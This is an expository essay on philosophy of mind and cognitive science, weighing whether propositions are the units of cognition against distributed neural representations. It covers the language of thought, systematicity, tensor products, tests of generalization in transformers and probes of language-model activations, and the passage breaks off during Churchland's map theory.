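# Are propositions the basic units of cognition? Sentences, neural representations and belief

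## What it means to call propositions the units of cognition

Cognition covers perceiving, remembering, reasoning and deciding, and people usually describe it by saying what someone believes and wants. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Sydney walks to the fridge because she wants a beer and thinks there is one inside. Philosophers call this way of explaining behavior folk psychology. Each belief or desire in such an explanation is specified by a sentence, such as "there is beer in the fridge", and a long tradition in philosophy and cognitive science takes these sentence-sized items to be what a mind consists of. Since the 1980s, a number of philosophers and neural-network researchers have disputed this. They hold that brains, and artificial networks that learn, store knowledge in the strengths of a great many connections, and that nothing in these systems need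 correspond to a single sentence. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "basic unit" means, and people have used the term in several senses.

### Propositions and attitudes

A sentence is a string of words in some language. A proposition is what a declarative sentence expresses, and it can be true or false. "The earth moves" and "la terra si muove", which Galileo might have said, are different sentences that express the same proposition. So, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* points out, a person today can share a belief with Galileo without sharing a language with him.

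A propositional attitude is a state, such as belief or desire, that is directed at a proposition. People can have different attitudes to the same proposition. Ahmed may hope that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life, while someone else doubts it and a third person fears it. A belief ought to match the world, so anyone who holds a false one has made a mistake. A desire is satisfied when the world matches it, and an unsatisfied desire involves no mistake of that sort.

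Philosophers disagree about what propositions are. On one standard view, which Chalmers (2025) sets out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a proposition is made of concepts that fit together roughly as words do in a sentence. On another, a proposition is the set of possible worlds (complete ways things could be) in which it is true. The second view has an awkward consequence for mathematics. "1 + 1 = 2" and "the cosine of 0 is 1" are both true in every possible world, so they come out as the same proposition, and anyone who believes one would believe the other. But the view also allows for content without sentence-like parts. A mouse's brain may hold something like a map of its surroundings, which isn't built like a sentence. Chalmers notes that such a map can still be right or wrong about the world, and that a theorist can specify its content as a set of possible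 worlds, or perhaps as a spatial structure.

Most of a person's beliefs are inactive at any given moment. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), Harry thinks plaid ties are hideous, but the thought seldom crosses his mind. When it does, his belief is occurrent, or active. The rest of the time, even when he is asleep, his belief is dispositional, meaning that he is prone to have the thought when something prompts it. This distinction does not require a dispositional belief to be stored like a note in a filing cabinet and taken out when it becomes occurrent. Dry salt, for example, is soluble without containing a record of dissolving.

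### Description, storage and operation

The claim that propositions are the basic units of cognition can be about description, storage or operation. As a claim about description, it means that propositions are a good way to say what a mind represents, and that attributing them helps to explain and predict behavior. As a claim about storage, it means that the mind keeps knowledge in proposition-sized pieces, so that a person who reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites acquires one more piece. As a claim about operation, it means that thinking takes such pieces as input and produces others, as when someone infers "the match is off" from "if it rains, the match is off" and "it is raining". The literature on inner sentences draws a similar distinction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* lists the idea that attitudes are relations to mental representations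 separately from the idea that mental processes are causal processes defined over the syntax, or form, of those representations.

The description claim is by far the weakest of the three, and a person can accept it while rejecting the other two. Propositions can also be units of storage without being units of operation, and vice versa. An archive of sentences in which a clerk finds things by matching words stores propositions but draws no inferences from them. A network might store all its information in overlapping connections and yet, whenever it reasons, produce a pattern of activity for one whole proposition after another.

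A chess program is the best-known example of a system that can be described using a proposition that nothing inside it represents. *Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) opens with a story from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who had heard a designer complain about a rival's program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent who relied on it could usually expect to chase the queen around the board. But nothing in the program meant "I should get my queen out early".

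Cummins describes ways the machine could bring its queen out too early without ever constructing the goal of doing so. He sets aside the case in which the program has a general rule to bring out its highest-rated piece in certain circumstances, and those circumstances tend to arise in the opening. The running machine would then construct the goal, so the proposition would be there and there would be no puzzle. Without such a goal, the program might still look at moves by its low-rated pieces first and turn to the queen only when none of those moves scores well. If its designer tuned the scoring to the middle and end of the game, where aggression pays, few opening moves will score well, and the search will reach the queen much too early. Or the program might have poor tactics for controlling the centre of the board, which good opponents exploit until only the queen can protect the knights.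 In that case, part of the habit lies outside the machine, in how its opponents play.

In either version, the designer's sentence describes the program well, but the program's memory holds no such sentence and no step of the computation uses it as a premise. This separates the description claim from the storage and operation claims without refuting them. The same program stores explicit representations of where the pieces stand and computes with them, so the storage and operation claims fail for one proposition but may hold for many others in the same machine. Cummins also does not accept that the program believes anything about early queens. In his account, a belief has to be available as a premise in reasoning and open to assessment against evidence, and the queen habit is neither. Someone who holds all three claims can agree with him and treat the designer's remark as shorthand.

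A milder version of the same difficulty arises with people. Anyone who knows that there are eight planets also seems to believe that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end, but no brain has a separate entry for each. The usual reply is that the belief in eight planets is explicit and the rest are implicit, meaning that the person can quickly derive them from an explicit belief. This reply works for the planets but not for the queen, because the advice cannot be quickly inferred from anything the program stores. Some human habits of mind may well be of the same kind, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts such cases as an underexplored challenge to the view that believing something means having a representation of it in the head.

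### Units, weights and activations

A possible alternative to proposition-sized storage comes from neural networks. A network consists of units, which are rough analogues of neurons, and connections between them. At any moment each unit has a number for its level of activity, and each connection has a number for its strength, called its weight. A unit multiplies the activity of each unit that feeds it by the weight of the connection between them, then adds up the results. In most networks it then passes the sum through another function, which does not matter for what follows.

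A neural network's activations, or activity levels, change with every new input, while its weights change only when it learns. On Chalmers's mapping, activations would encode occurrent attitudes and weights would encode dispositional ones. A sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France would then be encoded in the connection weights.

A set of activity levels is also a point in a space with one axis for each unit, called activation space. Three units with activities 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4, for example, give a point in a three-dimensional space. Similarity then has a geometrical meaning, since two patterns of activity are more similar the closer their points are.

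In a local code, each item has its own unit, such as one for chimpanzees and another for gorillas. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) defines a distributed code as one in which each item is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit takes part in many items. Ten on-off units can represent ten items in a local code. The same units have 1,024 possible patterns, but a network that used them all would soon mix them up.

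Memory in the networks that Hinton and colleagues describe also works differently from memory in an ordinary computer, which keeps each item at an address and retrieves it by copying what is there. In these networks, a pattern that is not active does not exist anywhere. The weights only make it possible to re-create the pattern when part of it arrives as a cue, and because each weight helps to re-create many patterns, no particular place holds any one of them.

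Distributed storage is evidence against the storage claim, but it leaves the operation claim open. Hinton and colleagues themselves advise against treating distributed codes as a rival to semantic networks (diagrams of linked concepts) or production systems (sets of if-then rules). They prefer to see these codes as one way of building such schemes out of neuron-like parts, but they warn that the higher-level scheme may capture only the coarse features of what the parts do.

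### Two facts in one row of weights

The smallest network that shows how this works has two input units, one output unit, and two weights joining them. Suppose it has to store the facts that a certain stool has three legs and a certain table has one. The input pattern (1, 1)/√2 stands for the stool and should produce an output of 3. The pattern (1, −1)/√2 stands for the table and should produce an output of 1. Both input units are active in both patterns, so the code is distributed.

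To store a fact, multiply its answer by its cue. (For outputs with several units this is the outer product of the two patterns; with a single output it is just the cue scaled by the answer.) To store both facts, add the results:

weights = 3 × (1, 1)/√2 + 1 × (1, −1)/√2 = (4, 2)/√2

To ask the network a question, present a cue, multiply each input by its weight, and add:

stool: (4 × 1 + 2 × 1)/2 = 3

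table: (4 × 1 − 2 × 1)/2 = 1

The same two weights produce both answers exactly, and neither weight is reserved for the stool or the table. Setting the first weight to zero lowers the stool's answer to 1 and the table's to −1, so damaging one connection makes both answers wrong.

The recall is exact because each cue has length 1 in activation space and the two are orthogonal, that is, at right angles, so what the network stores for one contributes nothing when the other is the cue. If they were not orthogonal, the facts would interfere with each other. For example, if the table's pattern were (1, 0), at 45 degrees to the stool's, the same recipe would give about 3.7 legs for the stool and 3.1 for the table. A plane has only two directions at right angles to each other, so this network cannot store a third fact without some interference. A network with a thousand input units has room for a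 thousand such directions.

Leakage can be useful when items are similar. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a network with a distributed code learns that chimpanzees like onions. The weight changes also make it more likely to respond that gorillas like onions, because the two apes have similar patterns over the same units. Under a local code, changing the chimpanzee unit's connections leaves the gorilla unit's connections unchanged, so a designer has to add another process to extend what was learned to gorillas. If the distributed network later learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, further weight changes link liking onions to what is peculiar to chimpanzees rather than to what the ape patterns share. When the items are unrelated, leakage is a nuisance, which researchers call interference.

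The storage claim fails here if a piece of knowledge has to be a physical part, a weight or group of weights that belongs to one fact and no other. But the row of weights is also a sum with one term for the stool and one for the table, and a person who knew both cues could write the two terms out separately. The pieces are harder to identify when the cues overlap and nobody has a list of them, as is normal in a network that has learned from experience. It therefore remains open whether one could ever remove what is stored about the stool and leave what is stored about the table intact.

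Three positions divide the field. Defenders of a language of thought, most famously the philosopher Jerry Fodor, hold that the mind stores and manipulates inner sentences, which it builds by combining reusable parts according to rules. Paul Churchland and his allies hold that knowledge is stored in the connection weights between neurons, and that these weights produce a map, an arrangement of points in activation space in which nearby points represent similar things. Dennett and others who start from behaviour hold that a person believes something if what they do and would do fits a certain pattern, whatever the machinery inside.

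## The case for sentence-like thought, and whether networks can match it

Jerry Fodor gave the language of thought hypothesis its modern form in his 1975 book *The Language of Thought*. In 1988, he and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn used the idea to argue against neural networks, which were then becoming popular. Their hypothesis combines the storage claim and the operation claim.

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn call theories of this type Classical and define them by two commitments. The first is that mental representations have a combinatorial syntax and semantics. Some representations are atoms and others have representations as parts, and the content of a complex one depends on the contents of its parts and how they are arranged. The second is that mental processes are sensitive to this structure. For example, a process might take any representation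 of the form "P and Q" and produce P, whatever P and Q are about.

They mean both commitments literally. If the thought that John loves Mary contains a symbol for John, then that symbol is a physical state of the brain, a physical relation makes it part of the larger thought, and these physical facts cause what the thinker does next. A machine that contained many sentences would not qualify unless their structure affected how it worked.

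Fodor's inner representations resemble a language only in having reusable parts and rules of combination, so his hypothesis does not imply that people think in silent English. In *Plato's Camera* (2012), Paul Churchland describes Fodor's inner sentences as hidden versions of public ones and accuses Fodor's side of projecting a human peculiarity onto cognition in general. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews replies that he has misread the hypothesis. Nobody in the debate confines these representations to humans, and much of the evidence their defenders cite comes from other animals.

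Fodor and Pylyshyn also correct the misreading that a Classical mind must consult written rules. A machine can infer P from "P and Q" because its designer wired it to, without storing the rule as a sentence. A Classical theorist can therefore accept that no sentence in the chess program's memory corresponds to its tendency to bring its queen out early.

### Why thoughts come in families

The oldest argument for inner structure starts from productivity, the capacity to understand an unlimited number of new sentences. Russin, McGrath and colleagues recount in *From Frege to ChatGPT* (2024) that Noam Chomsky made this capacity central to linguistics in the 1950s and 1960s. Someone who understands a sentence can also understand it with "and it rained" added to the end, then with another such addition, and so on, up to the limits of memory, attention and lifespan. A finite brain cannot hold an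 unlimited list of sentences with their meanings, but it can hold a vocabulary and some rules. The argument depends on setting those limits aside, and a critic may refuse to, since no actual person understands more than a finite number of sentences.

Systematicity needs no such idealization. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, use a longer example: anyone who understands "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" also understands "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". There are no "punctate" minds, which would understand the first sentence but not the second. Classical theories explain this by holding that the mind represents the first sentence as something like I(a, b, c), with one symbol for introducing and one for each person. A mind that can build this representation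 already has everything it needs to build I(b, c, a).

Inferences also come in families. Replacing *a* with a variable in I(a, b, c) lets one derive "someone introduced Bill to Claire", and replacing *b* gives "Ann introduced someone to Claire". Fodor and Pylyshyn's simplest case is "John went to the store and Mary went to the store", which both entails and contains "Mary went to the store". A process that responds only to the form of the longer sentence can detach the second half without ever going from truth to falsehood, however complex the halves are.

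It is harder to tell whether a particular speaker uses structure or a list. Russin and colleagues describe a toy language, devised by the philosopher Gareth Evans, that has ten names and ten predicates, and so a hundred sentences. One speaker might know the twenty meanings and a rule for combining them, while another might have learned each of the hundred sentences separately. Both would understand the same sentences, and philosophers such as W. V. O. Quine doubted that any observation of behavior could tell the speakers apart. Evans proposed teaching each speaker one sentence with a new name, such as "Fz", and then testing them on "Gz" and "Hz". The first speaker should understand these at once, while the second would have to learn each of them. Researchers now test neural networks in much the same way.

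### What would make a representation language-like

The modern case relies more on experiments than on these arguments. *The best game in town* (Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum, 2023) lists six properties of a language of thought and looks for them in vision, in infants and animals, and in quick intuitive judgment, where inner sentences might seem least likely.

The first property is having discrete constituents. Deleting "square" from "that is a pink square object" leaves "pink" intact, but in a picture of a pink square the same patch carries both the color and the shape. The second, role-filler independence, means that the symbol for John stays the same whether he loves or is loved, and that the role of lover stays the same whoever fills it. Maps lack full role-filler independence, because moving a tree marker changes what the marker conveys about location. Predicate–argument structure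 attaches a property to a thing so that the result is true or false, as in "John smokes". Logical operators are separate symbols for *not*, *and*, *or* and *if*. Inferential promiscuity means that the mind can use a representation in inference automatically and without natural language. The last property is abstract content, as when a symbol stands for bottles in general without specifying a shape or color.

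Quilty-Dunn and colleagues predict that the six properties cluster, so finding some in a mental system makes the others more likely. They do not require all six. They also grant that minds use pictures, maps and perhaps network-like formats alongside inner sentences.

In a 2021 vision experiment by Hafri, Bonner, Landau and Firestone, participants looked for a particular arrangement, such as a phone in a cup. They were more likely to mistakenly respond to an egg in a pan than to a book on a table. An egg in a pan doesn't look much like a phone in a cup, but in both scenes one thing contains another. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues conclude from this result that vision represents containment independently of the things involved, a property called role-filler independence. The result counts against any code that ties containment to particular objects. It is weaker evidence against distributed codes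 in general, because a network that places all containment scenes near one another in activation space would make the same mistakes.

Their evidence on infants comes from Pomiechowska and Gliga (2021), who recorded electrical activity from the scalps of infants too young to talk. The infants saw an object, which then changed into another object of the same kind or a different kind. When the first object was of an unfamiliar kind, such as a stapler, a signal associated with sustained attention responded equally to both changes. When it was of a familiar kind, such as a bottle, the signal grew only if the kind changed. So the infants seem to have remembered the category "bottle" but not how the particular bottle looked. They had no word for it, so this is good evidence for abstract content without public language. But a category could just as well be a region of a map of similarity, which is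 how Churchland would describe it.

The case for inner sentences is therefore stronger when several of the properties occur in the same system. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues find this in object files, the temporary records that vision uses to track things as they move. People can forget an object's color but remember its orientation, or the reverse. They can also remember a color correctly but assign it to the wrong object. We would expect such errors if the record had detachable parts, but not if it were a single picture.

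Piantadosi and colleagues (2016) studied how people learn concepts that involve logical operators. They taught people invented words such as "wudsy", meaning the tallest object that is either blue or green, and compared their learning with that of several computer models. Models that relied on similarity to past examples matched people's learning poorly. Models with a full set of logical connectives did better than models that had to build them all from one, and models that also had quantifiers such as "all" did best. This favors sentence-like hypotheses over the rival models tested, though Quilty-Dunn and colleagues accept that some other network might fit the same data.

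### Remembering one thing that happened

The *Plato's Camera* review makes a different argument, starting from Churchland's own theory. In that theory, the brain slowly learns similarity maps for faces, colors and so on, and activity at a point on a map represents what is present now. Suppose someone remembers three red tomatoes falling on the kitchen floor and smashing. There may be a region for red on a map of colors, one for tomatoes on a map of fruit and vegetables, one for three on a map of number, and one for the kitchen on a map of places. But the event isn't on any of these maps. To remember it, the brain needs a lasting link between the four regions, so that activity in one tends to revive activity in the others.

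Ordinary facts pose the same problem. A woman walking her dog meets a colleague, who points out her own house. The woman now knows something that was on neither her map of faces nor her map of the neighborhood. She learned it in a single encounter, as some animals can too. According to the review, the new link between face and house is discrete, because it is distinct from most others, and it is composed of regions that also take part in other memories. The review concludes that the link is a sentence in the language of thought.

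That conclusion goes too far. A bare link between red, three, tomato and kitchen would be the same for three red tomatoes in a kitchen as for three tomatoes in a red kitchen. To distinguish them, the link has to record what is red, and the example doesn't show how it does so. In Quilty-Dunn and colleagues' terms, the argument establishes discrete constituents but not yet predicate–argument structure. A distinct memory also doesn't need its own connections, since the network that stored the legs of a stool and a table kept both facts in the same two weights. The argument does succeed against any theory that has only slowly learned maps and passing activity on them, because something has to link the maps quickly, one case at a time.

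### The dilemma for networks

Fodor and Pylyshyn compare two simple machines to show what they think networks lack. The first is a network with a connection from a node labeled "A and B" to a node labeled "A". When the first node becomes active, it excites the second, so the network in effect infers A from "A and B". The second machine writes symbols on a tape, and whenever something of the form "P and Q" appears there, it writes P.

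On the tape, the symbol for "A and B" contains the symbol for A. In the network, the label "A and B" contains "A", but the node it labels has no part that means A, and the network would run the same without any labels. The tape machine can either infer both A from "A and B" and C from "C and D", or infer neither. The network needs a separate connection for each inference, and its designer could easily leave one out.

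A distributed code does not by itself remove the difficulty. A pattern over a thousand units has a thousand parts, but they may all be meaningless on their own. Even when the units stand for features, the features are not parts of a concept in the way that words are parts of a sentence. "Has a handle" may help to define "cup", but the concept of a cup does not contain it as "John loves Mary" contains the word "Mary".

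Fodor and Pylyshyn consider repairing this by building the roles into the features. The thought that John loves Mary becomes the set {John-as-agent, loves, Mary-as-patient}, where the agent does something and the patient has it done to them. This works until the network has to represent two thoughts at once. "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" becomes {John-as-agent, loves, Mary-as-patient, Bill-as-agent, hates, Sally-as-patient}, but "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" and "John hates Mary and Bill loves Sally" produce the same set. More specific features, such as John-as-lover-of-Mary, would distinguish these thoughts, but the network would then need about as many basic features as English has sentences, whereas people need only a vocabulary of words.

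Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument poses a dilemma for connectionists. If a network has no structured representations, it only associates one thing with another, and its systematicity is an accident. If it does have them, it is a Classical machine built from neuron-like parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn accept networks of the second kind but deny that they offer a new theory of thought. They compare the network and the thinking it implements to different levels of science, such as the physics of atoms and the study of rivers, and would happily leave the lower level to connectionists.

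Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that connectionists had been trying to build structured representations for years, so structure could not be the main point of disagreement. If they are right, the first half of the dilemma applies to few connectionists, and the argument depends on the second half, the claim that every network with structure merely implements a Classical machine.

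### Binding names to roles

The best-known attempt to solve this problem is by Paul Smolensky, a connectionist cognitive scientist. According to Goodale and Mascarenhas, he fully accepted that systematicity comes almost automatically in symbol systems but takes extra work to achieve in networks. He proposed using a tensor product to bind each filler, such as John, to a role, such as lover.

Suppose a network represents John as the pattern (1, 2) over two units and Mary as (2, −1). The simplest way to represent both is to add the patterns, which gives (3, 1). Since the order of addition makes no difference, "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" both give (3, 1), so we can't tell from the sum who loves whom.

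Now give each role a pattern too: (1, 1) for the lover and (1, −1) for the loved. To bind a name to a role, multiply each number in the name by each number in the role. This is the outer product that stored facts in the weights of a network in the previous section, but here it produces a pattern of activity over a grid of four units:

| | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| John as lover | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
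| Mary as loved | 2, −2 | −1, 1 |
| **Sum: "John loves Mary"** | **3, −1** | **1, 3** |
| Mary as lover | 2, 2 | −1, −1 |
| John as loved | 1, −1 | 2, −2 |
| **Sum: "Mary loves John"** | **3, 1** | **1, −3** |

(The verb would need its own role, but we can ignore it here because it is the same in both sentences.) The first column of each sum is (3, 1), the plain sum from before, so only the second column distinguishes the sentences.

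To find out who the lover is in "John loves Mary", multiply each row of the grid by the lover's pattern, add, and divide by 2, which is the squared length of that pattern:

top row: (3 × 1 − 1 × 1)/2 = 1

bottom row: (1 × 1 + 3 × 1)/2 = 2

The result is (1, 2), which is John. The same steps with the pattern for the loved give (2, −1), which is Mary. Any other names could take their places, so a network that can represent one of the sentences this way can also represent the other. As with the stool and the table, recovery is exact because the two role patterns are at right angles.

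The network can also hold two thoughts at once, such as "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally", by binding the whole grid for each clause to a further role, "first clause" or "second clause". If all the bindings went onto one grid instead, the agent's role would return a mixture of John and Bill, and the earlier confusion would return. With two-number roles, each such step doubles the number of units, so deeply nested sentences need very many units. However, the network still needs only a handful of roles, rather than a new feature for every sentence.

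Quilty-Dunn and colleagues object that tensor products only simulate composition, because the original elements do not keep their identity. The example partly supports this objection. John contributes one pattern to the grid when he is the lover and a different one when he is loved, and no unit in the finished grid represents only him or only Mary. The written word "John", by contrast, is the same four letters in both sentences. John's original pattern reappears unchanged only when some process extracts it from the grid.

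But a process may not need to extract it. If the network reverses the signs in the second column of the grid for "John loves Mary", it gets the grid for "Mary loves John". The same reversal swaps lover and loved for any pair of names, including names new to the network. So the operation responds to the structure of the thought, as the second Classical commitment requires, although no symbol for John or Mary appears at any stage. It does not meet the literal version of the first commitment, in which the constituents are physical parts that cause the system's behavior. A network that worked like this throughout would be neither a mere associator nor a Classical machine, so the dilemma would leave out a possibility.

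Fodor and Pylyshyn's defenders still have a good reply, which is that a theorist chose these roles and put them at right angles, and nothing in the general idea of a network required it. Goodale and Mascarenhas argue similarly that connectionist accounts of systematicity have so far depended on strong constraints built into their design. It therefore matters what networks do when nobody gives them roles.

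### What trained networks do

Large language models write fluent new sentences, but they were trained on so much text that it is hard to tell which of those sentences have a structure absent from their training data. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, review tests designed to avoid this problem. Most of them use transformers, the type of network used in current language models. A transformer keeps a separate list of activations for each token (a word or part of a word) and repeatedly updates it with information from other tokens. The researchers train a transformer on a restricted artificial dataset, then test it on combinations they held back.

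Standard transformers are almost perfect at handling a familiar word in a familiar structure where they have not seen it before, such as a noun that was always a subject in training and is now an object. But Yao and Koller (2022) found that they failed almost completely when the structure itself was new, such as a deeper nesting of phrases than any in training. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) traced many of these failures to quirks in how the test's answers were formatted. When they removed the quirks without changing the meanings, transformers did much better. In a 2025 experiment, Ahuja and colleagues trained models only on text in which each verb stood next to its subject. The models still made verbs agree with subjects many words away.

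Lake and Baroni's 2023 paper in *Nature* is the most famous attempt to answer Fodor and Pylyshyn directly. They made up small languages in which some nonsense words stand for colored discs and others for operations on them. "Fep" might mean a red disc and "blicket" "three of the preceding", so "fep blicket" means three red discs. The network receives a few examples and a question in one input, and must output the right row of discs. One color word appears in the examples only by itself, and the question combines it with an operation, which is close to Evans's test with a newly learned name.

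Lake and Baroni trained a transformer on many of these languages so that it practiced working out a new one from examples, a procedure called meta-learning. Millière and Buckner report that the network matched human accuracy and made errors typical of humans. GPT-4, then a leading language model, scored 58% on the task, but a score from 2023 is a poor guide to what later models can do.

Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the best-performing version of the network on 100 new strings in the language that Lake and Baroni had used for testing. They ran each string with every assignment of words to colors. The network got 51 strings right under every assignment, 24 under only some, and 25 under none. Its success also depended on details that should not matter. For one string, its accuracy was 62% when the held-back color was green and 16% when it was yellow.

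In training, every operation the network saw produced between two and eight discs. Afterwards it could learn words for repeating something two to eight times, though less reliably for the higher numbers, for which it had seen fewer examples. It could not learn to repeat something nine times, or even once, which only requires leaving it unchanged. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained new versions without any rules of length four, those versions could not reliably learn rules of that length.

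These are serious failures for a network that was supposed to have learned rules, because a rule for repeating something *n* times has no exception at four. But Goodale and Mascarenhas did not give their new questions to people, so the contrast with human performance is still their prediction, though a very plausible one. Their experiments also tested only one training method on one narrow task. They show that Lake and Baroni claimed success too early, but they don't show how a current language model would do.

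Other researchers have looked inside networks for signs of structure. In 2023 Feng and Steinhardt studied how language models track which property goes with which person. Given the text "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", the models they studied tag the activations for "Greg" with an added pattern of activity, and those for "nurse" with a matching one. Laura and her profession get a different pair of tags. When asked about Greg, the model retrieves the profession whose tag matches his. Feng and Steinhardt call these tags binding vectors, and when they swapped them, the models' answers changed to match.

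Adding vectors failed for John and Mary, but it is enough here because a transformer already keeps Greg and Laura in separate places. The tag only has to record which items belong together. It is less powerful than a full scheme of roles, since a tag shared by John and Mary would not show which of them loves the other.

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt then built propositional probes in 2024. A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from a network's activations. Theirs pick out names, jobs and other items, then use the binding vectors to pair them into statements such as "WorksAs(Greg, nurse)". The researchers developed the probes on simple template sentences, but the probes also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. When a misleading prompt led the model to answer wrongly, the probes sometimes still recovered the facts given in the text.

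The probes show that the model's activations contain the ingredients of certain propositions, and the pairings between them, in a form that can be read out. They don't show that the model thinks in such formulas, because the researchers chose a short list of predicates in advance and the probe writes the propositions. Chalmers has proposed a running log of everything a system thinks, which would need a vastly longer list. The probe results concern what a model takes from the text it is given, so they bear on the operation claim but leave open how its weights store what it learned in training.

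Two studies from 2025 that Millière and Buckner describe come closer to symbol processing. In one, transformers trained on an artificial task learned to bind variables to values, using activation space as an addressable memory. In the other, Tang and colleagues worked out how a trained transformer combines familiar elements in new ways, and found that one set of components passes on positions and another fetches the arguments of a function. Nobody designed these mechanisms into the networks. But both studies used artificial tasks, and Millière and Buckner think it is still undecided whether such mechanisms amount to a Classical architecture.

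### Building symbols or replacing them

A perfect score on every test of recombination would not settle the debate, because Fodor and Pylyshyn always allowed that a network could behave systematically by implementing symbols. Goodale and Mascarenhas add that a model may reproduce systematic behavior without explaining it. They imagine creatures whose language has just four sentences, *aRa*, *aRb*, *bRa* and *bRb*. A list of the four would reproduce everything the creatures say but would not explain why every creature has all four sentences and none has only three.

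Evidence from inside a network is more useful. If the network implements symbols, it should have a pattern for John that stays the same whether he loves or is loved. Replacing that pattern with Mary's should change every inference that depends on John, exactly as the symbolic account predicts, and leave other inferences unchanged. If the network uses something other than symbols, researchers should find operations that rearrange a thought without isolating its parts, like the reversal of signs in the tensor grid.

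Errors are also evidence. As Fodor and Pylyshyn report his view, Smolensky thinks that laws about concepts are only approximately true and that the exact laws hold at the level of finer features. In that case, a network's mistakes should depend on the geometry of its code, and it should confuse two names more often the more their patterns overlap. A Classical theorist can attribute a few such errors to imperfect hardware, but that explanation is less convincing if the errors are widespread and the theory of symbols does not predict which ones will occur. Lake and Baroni's network, which got worse at repetition as its training examples got rarer, does not look like a faulty implementation of a rule.

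That leaves the question of why there are no punctate minds. Goodale and Mascarenhas think symbol systems explain this by default, but they concede in a footnote that one can write a grammar in which only *a* may come first. A mind with that grammar would still be a symbol system, but it could think *aRb* and not *bRa*. They set such grammars aside as more complicated than ordinary ones. So the Classical explanation also rests on an assumption, which is that minds have the simpler grammar.

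A connectionist could try to justify a similar assumption by how networks learn. They could train many networks from different starting points, hold back different recombinations from each, and count how many end up punctate. If almost none did, and the mathematics of learning explained why, connectionists could explain systematicity without building it in by hand. Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma would then depend on what the networks had learned. If they had all learned discrete, reusable parts, Fodor and Pylyshyn could fairly call them Classical machines whose structure came from training.

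## Maps in activation space instead of sentences

Paul Churchland would rather explain cognition without inner symbols. In his view, a brain stores its general knowledge as maps in activation space and thinks by turning one pattern of activity into another. He developed this view in *A Neurocomputational Perspective* (1989), *The Engine of Reason, the Seat of the Soul* (1995) and *Plato's Camera* (2012). Near the end of *The Engine of Reason*, in a passage reprinted online as *Paul M. Churchland on Commonsense and Cognition*, he writes that readers probably opened the book assuming that "the basic units of human cognition" are thoughts, beliefs, desires and the like, that a sentence identifies each of them, and that computing means inferring some from others. He calls these assumptions natural and universal, but "probably mistaken".

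In that passage, he rejects propositions as units of storage and operation. He had also argued earlier against using them to describe the mind.

### The argument against folk psychology

In a 1981 article, *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, Churchland argued that folk psychology is a theory, and probably a false one. People explain each other's behavior with generalizations they rarely state, such as that anyone who fears that something will happen wants it not to happen. This law holds for any proposition a person might fear, much as a law of physics relating force and acceleration holds for any amount of force. But a theory with laws can be wrong. Chemists once explained burning by the release of a substance called phlogiston, and when they found a better explanation they concluded that phlogiston didn't exist. Churchland was an eliminativist, which means he expected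 a better theory to show that beliefs and desires don't exist either.

He complained that folk psychology explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, memory, learning, or how someone hits a moving car with a snowball. He also thought it had hardly changed since the ancient Greeks and did not connect with neuroscience.

Some of this criticism is unfair. A theory of why people act as they do doesn't have to explain sleep, and a theory may stop changing because it works. In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor pointed out how well folk psychology predicts behavior. If a stranger says on the telephone that he will meet your flight on Thursday, you can predict where he will be on Thursday. A false theory can also make good predictions, as earth-centered astronomy did. But someone who wants to replace folk psychology needs a rival that predicts such behavior as well, and neuroscience has not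 produced one.

The complaint about learning is harder to answer. If learning means forming and revising beliefs, an infant needs the apparatus for having beliefs before it can learn anything, and folk psychology doesn't explain where that apparatus comes from. Fodor answered that much of it is innate.

Many critics have also said that eliminativism refutes itself, since Churchland must believe that there are no beliefs. He replied with a parody in which a vitalist argues that anyone who denies that a vital spirit keeps living things alive has no vital spirit, is therefore dead, and so cannot be denying anything. The argument fails because it assumes the theory in dispute. The parody is fair, but Churchland still needs another account of what he is doing when he asserts something. *Brainwork*, McCauley's review of *A Neurocomputational Perspective*, notes that Churchland relaxes his eliminativism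 at several points in that book.

Patricia Churchland, a philosopher of neuroscience and Paul's wife and frequent collaborator, argued in *Neurophilosophy* (1986) that a theory of thinking modeled on sentences has trouble explaining how animals and infants solve problems without language. She added that the human brain, which evolved from the brains of animals without language, probably still uses the mechanisms it inherited. If so, sentences are a recent addition that one species uses mainly for communication. This is a good argument against the view that people reason in English, but it needs another premise to work against Fodor, because he never limited his inner sentences to creatures that speak.

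Another argument concerns speed. In *Neurophilosophy at Work*, Churchland (2007) recalls a conclusion reached in the 1950s by John von Neumann, who designed the standard architecture for digital computers. Signals travel about a million times more slowly along a nerve fiber than in a computer, and neurons are too inaccurate for long calculations because errors build up with each step. A brain makes up for this by doing a huge number of things at once. By Churchland's figures, its roughly 100 trillion connections can all operate together at least ten times a second. These figures rule out a brain that works through thousands of steps one after another, but Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that a Classical machine could also apply its rules to many symbols at the same time.

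### What it is to think with a map

Churchland's positive theory begins with a layer of units and the weights leading into it. The weights determine where in the layer's activation space each input lands. Training adjusts them little by little until inputs that call for the same response land near one another, and after enough training the points form clumps. The middle of a clump is a prototype, such as a typical female face, and the region around it is what Churchland means by a concept. Less typical cases lie further out, and doubtful ones lie near the border with another region. (He also describes two faster kinds of learning, which redeploy or share maps that already exist.)

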